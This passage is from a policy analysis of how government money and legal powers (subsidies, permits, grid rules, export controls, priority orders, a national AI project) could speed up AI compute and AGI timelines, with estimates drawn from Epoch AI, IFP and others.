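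Most of the growth in American memory production will come after 2030. ITIF's *US Semiconductor Manufacturing Tax Credits Must Be Extended and Broadened* (2025) cites a projection that the United States will have 10 percent of the world's leading-edge DRAM production by 2035. The first New York fab opens only in late 2030, so the share in 2030 will probably be much lower. ITIF also cites a forecast that total American fab capacity will triple between 2022 and 2032, but that forecast covers all kinds of chips and includes projects that companies would have built anyway.

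### Security of supply

Judging the CHIPS Act by how much it sped up AI may be unfair, because Congress had other aims. The US share of the world's chipmaking capacity fell from about 37 percent in 1990 to about 10 percent in 2022, and lawmakers worried about relying on factories in East Asia. They told the Commerce Department to prioritise secure chip supplies for defence and critical infrastructure. By that standard, moving a fab from Taiwan to Arizona would count as a success even if it added no capacity.

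The security argument also has some bearing on AGI. If there is a 2 percent chance each year that a war or blockade cuts off Taiwan's chips, the chance over ten years is about 18 percent. Frontier labs would then lose most of their supply of new chips, and a few gigawatts of chips a year from Arizona would be far more valuable than they are now. The Arizona fabs would still depend on unfinished packaging plants, imported tools and Korean memory.

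Security also explains some of the delay. The Biden administration wanted companies to meet goals on accountability, regional development and help for disadvantaged groups, so officials had to check for these as well as for sound finances. The Congressional Research Service suggests that using fewer criteria could speed up reviews but would mean more risk and less accountability. A programme designed only for speed could drop many of these criteria and reuse the office and contracts that Commerce took two years to create.

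Nobody can observe what would have happened since 2022 without the law, and those years were unusual in two ways. Chipmakers were coming out of a glut when the programme began, so they had less reason to hurry than they do now. Their largest customers then became so eager for chips that they could get chipmakers to adopt schedules that the grants had not secured. In a long slump, the same grants might have saved fabs that companies would otherwise have abandoned, and they would look much more important.

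Japan is a useful comparison because TSMC also built there with generous public support. It announced its first fab in Kumamoto in 2021 and finished it in 2024. This shows that a subsidised fab need not take five years, but not that an advanced fab in Arizona could have opened as quickly, because the Kumamoto fab makes older chips, which are easier to produce. TSMC is now building an advanced fab next to it. The Congressional Research Service suggests that good working relations with Japanese partners and suppliers on the first fab may have influenced that plan. It also notes that local authorities and colleges set up training to staff the new fabs.

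## The legal record on powers other than money

Permits and visas caused some of the delays to CHIPS Act fabs, and a government controls both regardless of its budget. It can also decide who may buy certain chips, how long a grid study takes and whether competitors may work together. Removing a delay can make new compute available sooner, while a rule about who may buy chips mainly changes who gets existing compute.

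### What a year is worth to a data centre

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) modelled a 100-megawatt AI data centre over a twelve-year life in ten countries. The table shows how much value an American data centre would lose from various setbacks.

| Setback | Loss of lifetime value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $550 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
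| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| 20 percent tariff on servers from Taiwan, with buyers paying 60 percent of it | $172 million |

The data centre is worth about $10 billion over its life, so a year's delay costs 5.5 percent of that. Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that governments should speed up approvals instead of spending public money on energy subsidies or tax cuts. They relied mostly on public data and warn that many of their assumptions are open to dispute.

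Opening a site early helps its owner but may not increase total compute. If chips are the binding constraint, a site that opens a year early gets chips that another site would have used. Faster approval adds compute only where chips would otherwise have waited for a building or for power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to host more of the build-out, but they don't call for a faster build-out overall.

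A large project takes an estimated 22 months from approval to running chips in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. Public programmes can be even slower. In June 2025, OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, received its first Nvidia chips, and the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in its planned AI "gigafactories". By December, Abilene was running about 100,000 chips, while the Commission was still preparing its formal call for proposals. Abilene was unusually fast, but a shortage of chips or turbines does not explain why the Commission took so long to issue a call.

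### Environmental review and federal land

The federal environmental reviews that applied to some CHIPS Act fabs can also affect data centres. A data centre on private land may not need a review, but a gas pipeline or transmission line that serves it often does.

In May 2025 the Supreme Court's decision in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* made environmental reviews harder to challenge by telling judges to defer to agencies on how much a review has to cover. Two months later President Trump ordered agencies to find or create exemptions for large data centres and the power equipment that serves them. These changes could save a year or more on a project that is otherwise ready to build, but they wouldn't speed up one that is still waiting for a turbine.

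There is little evidence yet of the effect of Trump's order. A data centre approved just after it would open in the second half of 2027 if the project took 24 months. The order also leaves state and local rules in place. State or local agencies usually issue the air permits for gas turbines, and cities and counties control zoning. The main drawback of a lighter review is that people who live nearby may learn less about pollution before construction starts.

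Building on federal land gets around some local opposition, because a county usually has less power to refuse a project there. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites for data centres and power stations: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River. But leasing federal land can trigger a federal environmental review. Cheap land is also worth little to a developer. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that differences in land and labour costs hardly affect a project's returns, because chips and servers make up most of the cost. A federal site is valuable mainly if it comes with a strong grid connection.

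### Rules for connecting to the grid

Changing the rules for grid connections could save a lot of time for very little public money, but changing the rules is also slow. Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026) traces the current American effort to October 2025, when the energy secretary asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, to speed up connections for large electricity users.

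FERC responded on 18 June 2026 by ordering six regional grid operators to justify their rules or propose better ones. This was less than the Trump administration wanted, according to *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026). The orders themselves did not change any operator's rules, but FERC commissioner David LaCerte said the agency would dictate solutions if the operators failed to find them (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*).

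PJM had already proposed its own plan, which would have let it cut power to large users that did not bring matching new power stations. In October FERC rejected most of the plan, saying that the proposed cuts intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

PJM filed a new plan on 16 November. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026) says PJM would study power stations and large users together, ask for money earlier to deter speculative projects, and finish in one year instead of two. If the other steps took as long as before, saving 12 months would shorten a 55-month wait by about a fifth. A developer would still have to wait for the utility to build any upgrades.

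Past reforms are a reason for caution. In 2023, FERC ordered grid operators to improve their studies of new power stations. Three years later, the trade group Advanced Energy United saw significant progress on the reforms but no evidence yet that operators were processing connection requests faster (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators making 'significant progress' on generator interconnection reform*).

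A government can act within days to keep an existing power station open. In May 2025 the Energy Department used its emergency authority to order the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan not to close, and it later renewed the order. Electricity customers pay for this, and the method works only while there are old plants left to keep open.

### How American export rules reach foreign factories

An export control requires a seller to get a government licence before shipping a product to certain buyers. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues these licences. The United States also applies its controls to many chips that foreign companies make abroad, on the grounds that their factories use American technology. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the controls on foreign-made chips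 now cover advanced chips going to any country.

This lets Washington redirect supply quickly and without a subsidy. Two episodes show how much a rule can redirect and where the chips or components went.

### Memory that could no longer go to China

Chinese companies stockpiled high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the American controls of December 2024 took effect and closed the market. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung alone shipped 7 million HBM stacks to China that December, worth about $1.4 billion.

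In the next quarter, the four leading American designers bought about $0.7 billion more HBM than before, while everyone else bought about $1.7 billion less. So the American companies took up only about two-fifths of what other buyers gave up.

One likely reason is that the memory was not interchangeable. Samsung's stacks for China cost about $200 each and were reportedly mostly an older type, which Nvidia could not use in its new Blackwell chips. Samsung would first have had to change what it made.

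Packaging was another obstacle because TSMC's CoWoS lines were still full in early 2025, so the four designers could not have turned much extra memory into finished chips. The absence of Chinese buyers mattered more later that year, after TSMC had expanded packaging and HBM had become the scarcest part. By then American demand was also rising because newer chips carry more memory, so the controls caused only part of the shift.

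The controls required no subsidy, but memory makers lost customers and Chinese chip designers lost their supply. American labs probably got more compute as a result, but nothing suggests that the world's total compute increased.

### The H200 in 2026

The second episode began when President Trump said in December 2025 that he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. A January 2026 BIS rule capped sales at half the volume shipped to American customers. Exporters also had to certify that the sales would not delay American orders or use factory capacity that American customers needed. IFP estimates that the cap could allow up to one million chips, with about four times the computing power of the chips China could manufacture in 2026.

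Nvidia had made about 250,000 new H200s by early March, but neither government had cleared the way for large sales. Nvidia then stopped making them and moved the TSMC capacity to its newer Rubin chips, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Halts H200 Production on China Uncertainty* (2026). Nvidia needed no subsidy to make the change.

The H200 uses a 4 nm manufacturing process, and Rubin uses a 3 nm one. IFP reports that, according to TSMC, the two processes share 85 to 90 percent of their tools, so TSMC can convert production lines between them, though this takes time. Memory is easier to reallocate because the H200 and B200 use the same HBM stacks. At IFP's ratio of three delayed B200s for every four H200s, the 250,000 H200s could already have delayed nearly 190,000 B200s.

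On 17 March Huang said Nvidia was restarting H200 production because it now had licences for many Chinese customers, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says Company Firing Up H200 Production for China* (2026). Nobody has published how many extra Rubin chips the switch produced, and the number may be small because the halt was short. The episode is still good evidence that chips for China and chips for American labs compete for the same factories.

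Few deliveries followed the restart. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) found that shipments were still negligible in July, even though Washington had licensed more buyers. Beijing was by then the main obstacle, because it wanted Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that by November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong without Chinese approval, and that Nvidia had stopped sending more.

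Export and import rules can waste chips as well as redirect them. The H200s in Hong Kong had already used up scarce wafers and memory, but nobody was running them. An H200 draws about as much power as an H100, so these chips amount to about one gigawatt of AI capacity, more than half of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

### The argument for selling to China

Huang told Dwarkesh in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country" (quoted in Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). The main reasons to agree with him are that American companies lose revenue they could spend on research, and that Chinese companies that can't buy American chips have more reason to develop their own. ITIF (2025) adds that sudden rule changes hurt companies that designed products to comply with the old rules, and push customers in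 other countries towards Chinese suppliers.

The revenue argument is weak while chips are scarce. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related products to China in the quarter to October 2026, about 2 percent of its revenue. American customers want more chips than Nvidia can make, so it can use the same factory capacity to supply them instead. The argument would be much stronger in a glut, and ITIF made it in May 2025, before the worst of the shortage.

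It is harder to judge whether export controls led China to substitute its own chips for American ones. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Chinese-made chips dominated the country's market by August 2026. Supporters of sales can say that years of controls caused this. CNAS replies that Beijing was already spending billions on its own chips and that buying American hardware creates no lasting dependence. Beijing's refusal to admit 600,000 H200s supports CNAS, since a government that feared falling behind without American chips would probably have let them in. But American controls may be why Beijing values independence so highly.

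A middle position is to sell some chips while protecting the American lead in total compute. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* puts that lead at roughly nine to twelve times China's compute, and finds that the H200 has about 32 percent more processing power than Huawei's best chip. It warns that January's rule could allow as many as two million sales, twice IFP's upper estimate. The gap between the two estimates shows how hard it is to set a quantity limit, even for people who agree on the goal.

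Old stock may deserve different treatment from new production, since IFP found only weak evidence that selling it to China takes chips from American customers. Chinese buyers were reportedly paying about $27,000 a chip, compared with $30,000 to $34,000 on the open American market. If no American customer wanted the old chips even at the lower price, selling them to China would not have directly hurt American labs, though it would have helped their Chinese rivals.

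### Rented chips and smuggled ones

Chinese companies can also rent American chips in other countries. BIS (2026) issued a rule in November to stop them from evading the controls this way. A seller now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides significant compute to companies based in China. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. That equals about 760 H200s, a tiny number for a frontier lab.

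Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. If they turn these customers away, other companies could rent the chips within months, far sooner than anyone could build new capacity. But the data centres might not be close to the new customers or suited to training large models, and it is too early to know how many chips will go to new customers.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts many sales to companies with American headquarters. The exemption matters because American companies also need foreign sites with electric power.

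Smuggling is a smaller target, though another buyer could likewise have used every smuggled chip. CNAS supports the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require exported chips to report their location. CNAS would also allow HBM sales only to approved chip designers, which should be easy to enforce because few companies buy HBM on its own.

### Competition law and secrecy

Competition law stops rivals from dividing up markets or agreeing on prices. A government could relax it within months to let labs share research or chipmakers plan new fabs together, but the gain is uncertain. Companies can already rent chips and power to each other, so they don't need a waiver to make the best use of existing data centres.

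The United States has relaxed these rules for industry before. The Alexander Hamilton Society's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, an essay in a student journal, describes SEMATECH, the chip research consortium of the late 1980s. Fourteen companies paid half of its $200 million yearly budget, the Defense Department paid the other half, and the consortium could not sell chips. In 2025 the Energy Department invited nuclear companies to plan fuel supply together, protected from antitrust claims, though new reactors will take years to build.

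Memory makers would be risky candidates for a waiver. Samsung and Hynix, now SK Hynix, pleaded guilty in 2005 to fixing DRAM prices in the United States. A memory maker can lose money when its rivals expand, so if the government let these companies plan together, they might agree to build less.

Governments can also help labs keep their models and methods secret. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for standards for high-security data centres and a centre to share information about security threats. Better security protects a lead, but it doesn't add chips or power. Strict secrecy could slow research, because labs would learn less from each other. Requiring security clearances would also exclude many foreign researchers.

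### Priority orders

A government can order companies to serve one customer first. In September 1942 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, persuaded Donald Nelson, the chairman of the War Production Board, to let him use AAA, the highest priority rating, when he needed it. Suppliers had to fill an AAA order before other orders for the same steel or motors, so some other war programmes waited longer. The rating could not increase the supply of copper, which was so scarce that the project borrowed about 14,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to wind its magnets. American war production grew enormously, but the Alexander Hamilton Society's essay attributes this to government-financed factories, guaranteed purchases and the conversion of civilian industry. The Defense Production Act of 1950 created a similar power over companies in the United States. A government using it could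 put a favoured lab ahead of Nvidia's other customers within weeks, but those customers would then wait longer.

### What Washington cannot order

American permits and priority orders have the least effect on the inputs that were scarcest in 2026, because much of their production is abroad. The United States can forbid TSMC from selling a chip to a Chinese company, but it can't compel TSMC to make more wafers in Taiwan. The same is true of HBM from South Korea and EUV tools from the Netherlands. Micron is American, but much of its DRAM is made in Taiwan and Japan.

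The governments with authority over these factories can do more. In 2024 the Dutch government promised about €2.5 billion for housing, transport, training and electricity around Eindhoven, partly to keep ASML from expanding elsewhere. Taiwan's government controls the power supply TSMC depends on, and it closed its last nuclear reactor in May 2025. The US government can try to influence decisions like these with arguments and offers, but it can't make them itself.

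American diplomacy has been more successful at restricting sales than at raising output. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has never licensed ASML to sell EUV tools to China, which leaves more tools for TSMC and the Korean memory makers. The trade deal with Taiwan may mainly have changed where TSMC builds its fabs.

Pressure on an ally can also threaten supply. In August 2025 the Commerce Department said it would end the standing permission for Samsung and SK Hynix to bring American tools into their memory fabs in China. It later approved yearly licences for 2026 instead. Cutting off the tools would have gradually reduced the fabs' output during the worst memory shortage in decades.

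In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a partnership on the AI supply chain, at a meeting that included Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. CNAS wants the partners to plan their subsidies together. Otherwise every government might pay for the same well-known bottleneck, such as leading-edge fabs, while nobody pays for a less visible input further up the chain. This is sensible, but it would still take several years for a plan made in 2026 to result in chips.

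A more immediate benefit might be preventing disputes. In 2019, during a quarrel over wartime labour, Japan tightened controls on exports to South Korea of three chemicals used in chips and displays. The two countries did not settle the matter until 2023. A similar dispute now could do more damage than a year of subsidies could repair.

### How states slow the build-out

Governments that say they want faster AI also tax the hardware it needs. A 20 percent tariff on servers from Taiwan would cost an American data centre about as much as a three-month delay, if buyers pay 60 percent of the tariff. They might pay less in a severe shortage. If every buyer in the world faced the same tariff, the elasticities used earlier (0.1 for supply and 1 for demand) imply that buyers would pay only about 9 percent of it. But when only one country imposes a tariff, suppliers can sell elsewhere, so that country's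 buyers pay a larger share.

The cost of uncertainty about the rules is harder to estimate. The Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system for AI chips in January 2025. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the system, but did not formally withdraw most of it until November 2026. Morrison Foerster says that companies were unsure in the meantime which parts still applied. A data centre takes about two years to build, so a developer could have planned and nearly finished one abroad before learning which rules covered its chips.

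Local bans are the bluntest restriction. In August 2025 the city of St. Charles, Missouri, stopped accepting data-centre proposals for a year after residents opposed a large project. A single city's ban mostly sends developers elsewhere, with some delay. Singapore, a much larger market, paused most new data centres from 2019 to 2022, and developers built across the border in Johor, Malaysia, instead.

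A ban across the United States would be far more serious, because about three-quarters of the world's AI compute is there. Developers could not quickly find sites and power for that much capacity elsewhere, so chips might pile up in warehouses even if TSMC and the memory makers delivered everything they had promised.

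## Projections of how much sooner a state programme could scale compute

A government could also combine its money and legal powers in one national AI project. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI its top recommendation. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), published by Epoch AI, estimates that such a project could let training runs reach a given size about two years earlier than expected. Most of that gain would come from pooling chips that companies already own or are about to buy under one organisation, so the estimate is weak evidence about what extra money would achieve.

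### From a budget to a training run

Berg and Ho start with the cost of earlier national projects. At its peak, the Manhattan Project took 0.4 percent of American GDP, equivalent to about $122 billion a year today. The Apollo programme took 0.8 percent, or about $244 billion. They then estimate how much computing three years of spending at the Apollo level would buy.

1. A fifth of the money pays for things other than hardware, which leaves about $195 billion a year.
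2. A dollar spent on H100s buys 22 billion operations per second, and later chips improve on this by 30 percent a year. Three years of purchases come to about 1.7 × 10^22 operations per second.
3. In practice chips reach about 40 percent of their top speed, but using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones doubles that speed.
4. Over 100 days, the chips would perform about 1.2 × 10^29 operations.

Their second method starts from Nvidia's sales. They value the AI hardware already in the United States at about $99 billion and expect American buyers to add about $230 billion a year. By the end of 2027 that would come to 27 million H100-equivalents, meaning chips with the combined speed of 27 million H100s. Berg and Ho say these could perform about 3 × 10^29 operations in 100 days, and their headline figure of 2 × 10^29 lies between the two results. (With the speed assumptions of the first method,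 27 million H100s would manage about 1.9 × 10^29.)

A training run of 2 × 10^29 operations would be about 500 times as large as xAI's run for Grok 3, the largest known in July 2025. If the largest runs grew fourfold a year, the industry would reach that size in mid-2029, about a year and a half after the national project. If they grew fivefold a year, a rate Epoch AI thinks labs could sustain for another year or two, the project's lead would shrink to about a year.

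### Power for 27 million chips

Berg and Ho calculate that the 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts. That figure now looks too low. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports a January 2026 count of more than 15 million worldwide, which together needed over 10 gigawatts. At the same average power per H100-equivalent, 27 million would need 18 gigawatts. If each year's new chips are 40 percent more efficient, as Berg and Ho assume, the total might be about 15 gigawatts.

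One possible reason for the gap is that the power assumptions include 40 percent utilisation. If the power estimate was reduced in proportion, it is too low, because a chip running at 40 percent of its theoretical maximum throughput still draws most of its rated power.

The project could still afford the higher figure of fifteen gigawatts. At 2025 prices, gas plants with that capacity would cost about $32 billion, compared with the $8 billion that Berg and Ho allowed for 7.4 gigawatts. Getting the turbines in time would be harder. Berg and Ho assume that the project would get gas plants that developers already planned to open in 2027, and would use priority orders under the Defense Production Act. This would keep the project on schedule by taking electricity from other users.

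The projection was also meant to show that one site could house the whole run, because that is the hardest case for power. The largest current and planned sites are much smaller than the run would need. Epoch AI's table of data centres lists Meta's Prometheus in Ohio at 760,000 H100-equivalents in May 2026, and Meta's Hyperion, the largest site planned for the start of 2028, at 3.7 million. A national project would need about seven times Hyperion's capacity and would probably have to spread its training over several sites.

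### Where the two years come from

According to Berg and Ho, pooling companies' chips would by itself give the largest project four to five times as much compute as it would otherwise have. If compute grows fourfold a year, this saves a little over a year, which is about what they credit to pooling. They assume the government can make the companies hand over their chips.

The rest of the gain seems to come from using every pooled chip for one training run. It doesn't come from extra chips either, because the project's $195 billion a year for hardware is slightly less than the $230 billion that Berg and Ho expected American buyers to spend anyway. They also note that the Apollo-scale budget is in line with Nvidia's sales trend. Labs don't put all their chips into one run. OpenAI spent only about a tenth of its 2024 research compute on the final runs of released models. A national project would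 lose much of the second year if it divided its chips as OpenAI did. If it used them all for one run, it would have none left for experiments or customers during those 100 days.

The two-year figure is still roughly consistent with newer data. A lab using all of Hyperion for 100 days at the start of 2028 could perform about 2.6 × 10^28 operations, an eighth of the national run. If compute grew fourfold a year, closing that gap would take a year and a half. So Berg and Ho were probably about right that one organisation with everybody's chips could train a much larger model than any single lab.

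The paper also says that it leaves out the effect of extra demand on prices. This hardly matters if the project takes over private purchases, because total demand stays the same, but it matters a great deal if the state spends $244 billion on top of what companies already spend.

### Private spending has overtaken the Apollo figure

The five largest corporate budgets for 2026 total up to $828 billion, about 3.4 times the Apollo-scale sum and nearly seven times the Manhattan-scale one.

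The chips have also come sooner than Berg and Ho expected. Emberson finds in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that pace, it would rise from 15 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026 to about 50 million by the end of the year. A more cautious projection, in which yearly additions grow 2.5-fold, gives about 40 million. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's capacity, which would be 30 to 37 million H100-equivalents at the end of the year.

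Berg and Ho counted only Nvidia's chips, and Google's made up about a quarter of capacity in mid-2024. Subtracting a quarter to match their count leaves 22 to 28 million, so American companies may have reached the 27 million forecast for the end of 2027 about a year early, without a national project. Google's share may have grown since mid-2024. Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, doubled the computing power it shipped between the second and third quarters of 2026. The number of chips rose by about 65 percent, and the rest of the increase came from better designs.

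### The same money in the 2026 market

The table below is the author's calculation, not Epoch AI's. The calculation assumes that a state adds $244 billion a year to the companies' $828 billion, an increase of 29 percent, and that the companies keep their dollar spending constant as prices rise. Before the state starts spending, a gigawatt costs $50 billion, the figure in Parekh (2026), in *AI Loops 101. What a Gigawatt of Data Center Buys*, and in Patel's estimates.

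The calculation converts extra capacity into time using Epoch AI's finding that quarterly additions of computing power have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, doubling the additions equals about nine months of growth, and increasing them by x percent equals log(1 + x/100) / log(2.5) years of growth.

| Supply elasticity | Price rise | Capacity the state gets in a year | Part taken from other buyers | Part new to the world | World compute arrives sooner by |
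|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 26% | 3.9 GW | 3.5 GW | 0.4 GW | 9 days |
| 0.3 | 22% | 4.0 GW | 3.0 GW | 1.0 GW | 24 days |
| 1 | 14% | 4.3 GW | 2.0 GW | 2.3 GW | 51 days |
| No price effect | 0% | 4.9 GW | 0 GW | 4.9 GW | 103 days |

The first row is the best guide to 2027, and the third might apply around 2030 if suppliers believed the programme would last. Even if it didn't raise prices, Apollo-scale spending would now bring compute scaling forward by little more than three months, because private spending has grown so large.

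The result depends on the starting figure of $828 billion. Some of that has nothing to do with AI, but it also leaves out Oracle, the smaller cloud companies and all of China. If only $500 billion were going into AI, the gain would be 14 days at an elasticity of 0.1 and 79 days at an elasticity of 1. The companies might also respond to higher prices by borrowing more, which would raise prices further and mean the state got less. This is a real possibility because demand for the output of AI models appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it (Sevilla 2026, *Is a compute crunch coming?*).

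A favoured lab could gain far more than the world as a whole. If the leading lab had four gigawatts and the state gave it all 3.9 from the first row, its compute would nearly double, which would otherwise take about six months at the fourfold yearly growth OpenAI managed in 2025. Other buyers would lose 3.5 gigawatts. Whether AGI came sooner would depend on how much those buyers had been contributing to progress towards it. The date could move by months if most of the lost chips would have run recommendation systems, but it might barely move if they would have gone to rival labs.

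### Aschenbrenner's case for mobilisation

*Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a 2024 essay in *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, makes a different argument for state involvement. Aschenbrenner projected the growth of the largest training clusters to 2030, when he expected a single cluster to cost more than $1 trillion and use over 20 percent of American electricity. He thought private companies would pay for most of this because AI revenue would justify it. He compared this spending with private investment in British railways, which in the 1840s totalled about 40 percent of a year's GDP.

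He wrote that even in 2024 willingness to spend didn't seem to be the binding constraint, and that companies were struggling to find power, land and permits. He therefore wanted the government to exempt projects from environmental review, override utility regulation and accept more natural gas. He expected the government to become more directly involved later, perhaps through a national consortium. His argument is mainly for loosening regulation, and it gives little support to a large public budget for chips.

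He was too optimistic about the cost and build time of gas plants. For a 100-gigawatt cluster, he calculated that about 40 drilling rigs could provide enough gas within a year, and that the power stations would cost about $100 billion. He expected a combined-cycle plant to take about two years. At 2025 prices the stations would cost more than $200 billion, and the wait has grown to five years. He did recognise that turbines would be harder to get than gas.

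His numbers for chips were good, but he misjudged how much chips would limit growth. He predicted that in 2026 AI would use about 25 percent of TSMC's 2024 leading-edge capacity, which he put at roughly 400,000 wafers a month, including the older 7 nm generation. AI's share of 3 nm output in 2026 comes to about a million wafers, or 22 percent of his annual total, before counting AI chips made on older lines. He concluded that chips would probably limit growth less than power, since AI could keep taking wafers from other products, but he didn't foresee that the newest designs would all need the same process generation at once. He was right that packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would be the first shortages, though he thought both would be comparatively easy to expand.

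### Epoch AI's argument that scaling will slow

In the analysis of lead times cited earlier for fabs and tools, Epoch AI also predicts that nobody will spend a thousand times more on compute in one go, because the returns are too uncertain. Investors will instead pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, wait for the resulting models to reach customers, and then decide whether to continue. Each step takes longer than the last, because a lab can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately but may have to wait for a new fab when it wants tens of millions.

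Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in a lab's compute adds about a year to the wait for new compute, although it acknowledges that the true figure could be much smaller. On the earlier trend, OpenAI would have had a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but the longer waits would delay that to around 2035. A state that could shorten those waits might therefore reach that scale years sooner.

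Investors have been bolder than this so far. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's spending on compute grew 2.2-fold in the year to mid-2025, to about $13 billion. For 2026, OpenAI committed to about $50 billion, nearly four times as much. Most of the large cloud companies are also investing ahead of their returns, and now spend more on capital than their operations bring in.

The part of the argument about physical limits has held up better. Companies that wanted to grow faster had to wait because TSMC's 3 nm lines and ASML's order book were full. These waits haven't yet clearly slowed the growth of total compute. Quarterly additions grew about sixfold a year in 2023 and 2.5-fold a year afterwards. Epoch AI finds some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant.

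| Forecast | What has happened by late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness: a cluster of about 1 million H100-equivalents around 2026 | 760,000 at one site in May, with over a million planned for the second half of the year | About right |
| Situational Awareness: $500 billion of AI investment in 2026 | Up to $828 billion from five companies, most of it for AI | Probably too low |
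| Situational Awareness: power limits growth more than chips | 3 nm logic and memory were the tightest inputs | Wrong for 2026 |
| Berg and Ho: 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027 | American companies were near that number about a year early | Too low |
| Epoch AI: cautious investors slow the growth of compute | Spending accelerated | Wrong so far |
| Epoch AI: longer waits for fabs and tools slow the growth of compute | The waits are real, but total growth hasn't clearly slowed | Undecided |

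Aschenbrenner's figure for 2028 will be harder to meet. He expected a cluster of about 10 million H100-equivalents, while Hyperion should have 3.7 million at the start of that year. The record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continues from Hyperion's level, a site would reach 10 million in late 2028.

### Why more compute is not the same as earlier AGI

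Days of compute would equal days of progress only if progress depended on compute alone. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, set out a model in which this is nearly true. They measure capability by METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks that AI systems can handle. In their model the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute. If training and experiments keep the same shares of a lab's chips, the result is simple:

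growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of compute

Here c is a constant estimated from OpenAI's record between 2018 and 2025. If compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon. OpenAI's spending plans imply slower growth from about 2028. With that slowdown, AI systems reach one-month tasks at 50 percent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. By the same logic, a permanent increase in compute worth nine days of growth would bring every milestone forward by about nine days.

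Whitfill and colleagues leave researchers out of their model. They assume that only compute limits better algorithms, which also rules out runaway progress from AI systems that do research. Recent data fit this assumption poorly. METR's latest doubling time is 3.6 months, about half the seven months used in the model. For compute to explain the change, its growth would have had to speed up just as much, and Epoch AI's figures show no such acceleration. Something else, possibly AI's help with research, must have contributed. METR's newer tasks also differ from its old ones, so part of the change may come from the measurement.

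Progress in algorithms can also reduce the time that a compute advantage saves. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that a year of such progress is equivalent to multiplying compute by about 3.5. If training compute also grows fourfold each year, effective compute grows 14-fold. Pooling chips to train a model with 4.5 times more compute would then save about seven months. If the project also ran 4.5 times more experiments, its algorithms would improve faster and the saving could return to about a year. A state that spent its whole budget on one training run would save only about seven months.

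It is also uncertain how much a larger training run would improve a model. Whitfill and colleagues tested their model on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which the algorithms stay nearly the same while the compute varies. A single slope explained about 91 percent of the variation in time horizons within each family and benchmark, but the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. Part of this levelling off disappeared after accounting for how developers had divided compute between model size and data. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the evidence decisive, and both families used far less compute than a run of 2 × 10^29 operations would.

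Some steps take time no matter how many chips a lab has. Berg and Ho note that labs test a recipe at intermediate sizes before a very large run, and that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed far more human effort than expected. A 500-fold jump would skip several sizes at which researchers normally discover what breaks. If two extra test runs took three months each, they would cancel half of the one-year gain from pooling.

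The answer also depends on how compute is measured. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. If the capacity to run agents is what matters for research, the nine days in the first row of the recalculation shrink to about six.

### A six-week delay that costs three days

A recent decision by Anthropic let forecasters run the conversion in the other direction. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company put off pretraining its next model until at least January 2027 for safety and security reasons. According to *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

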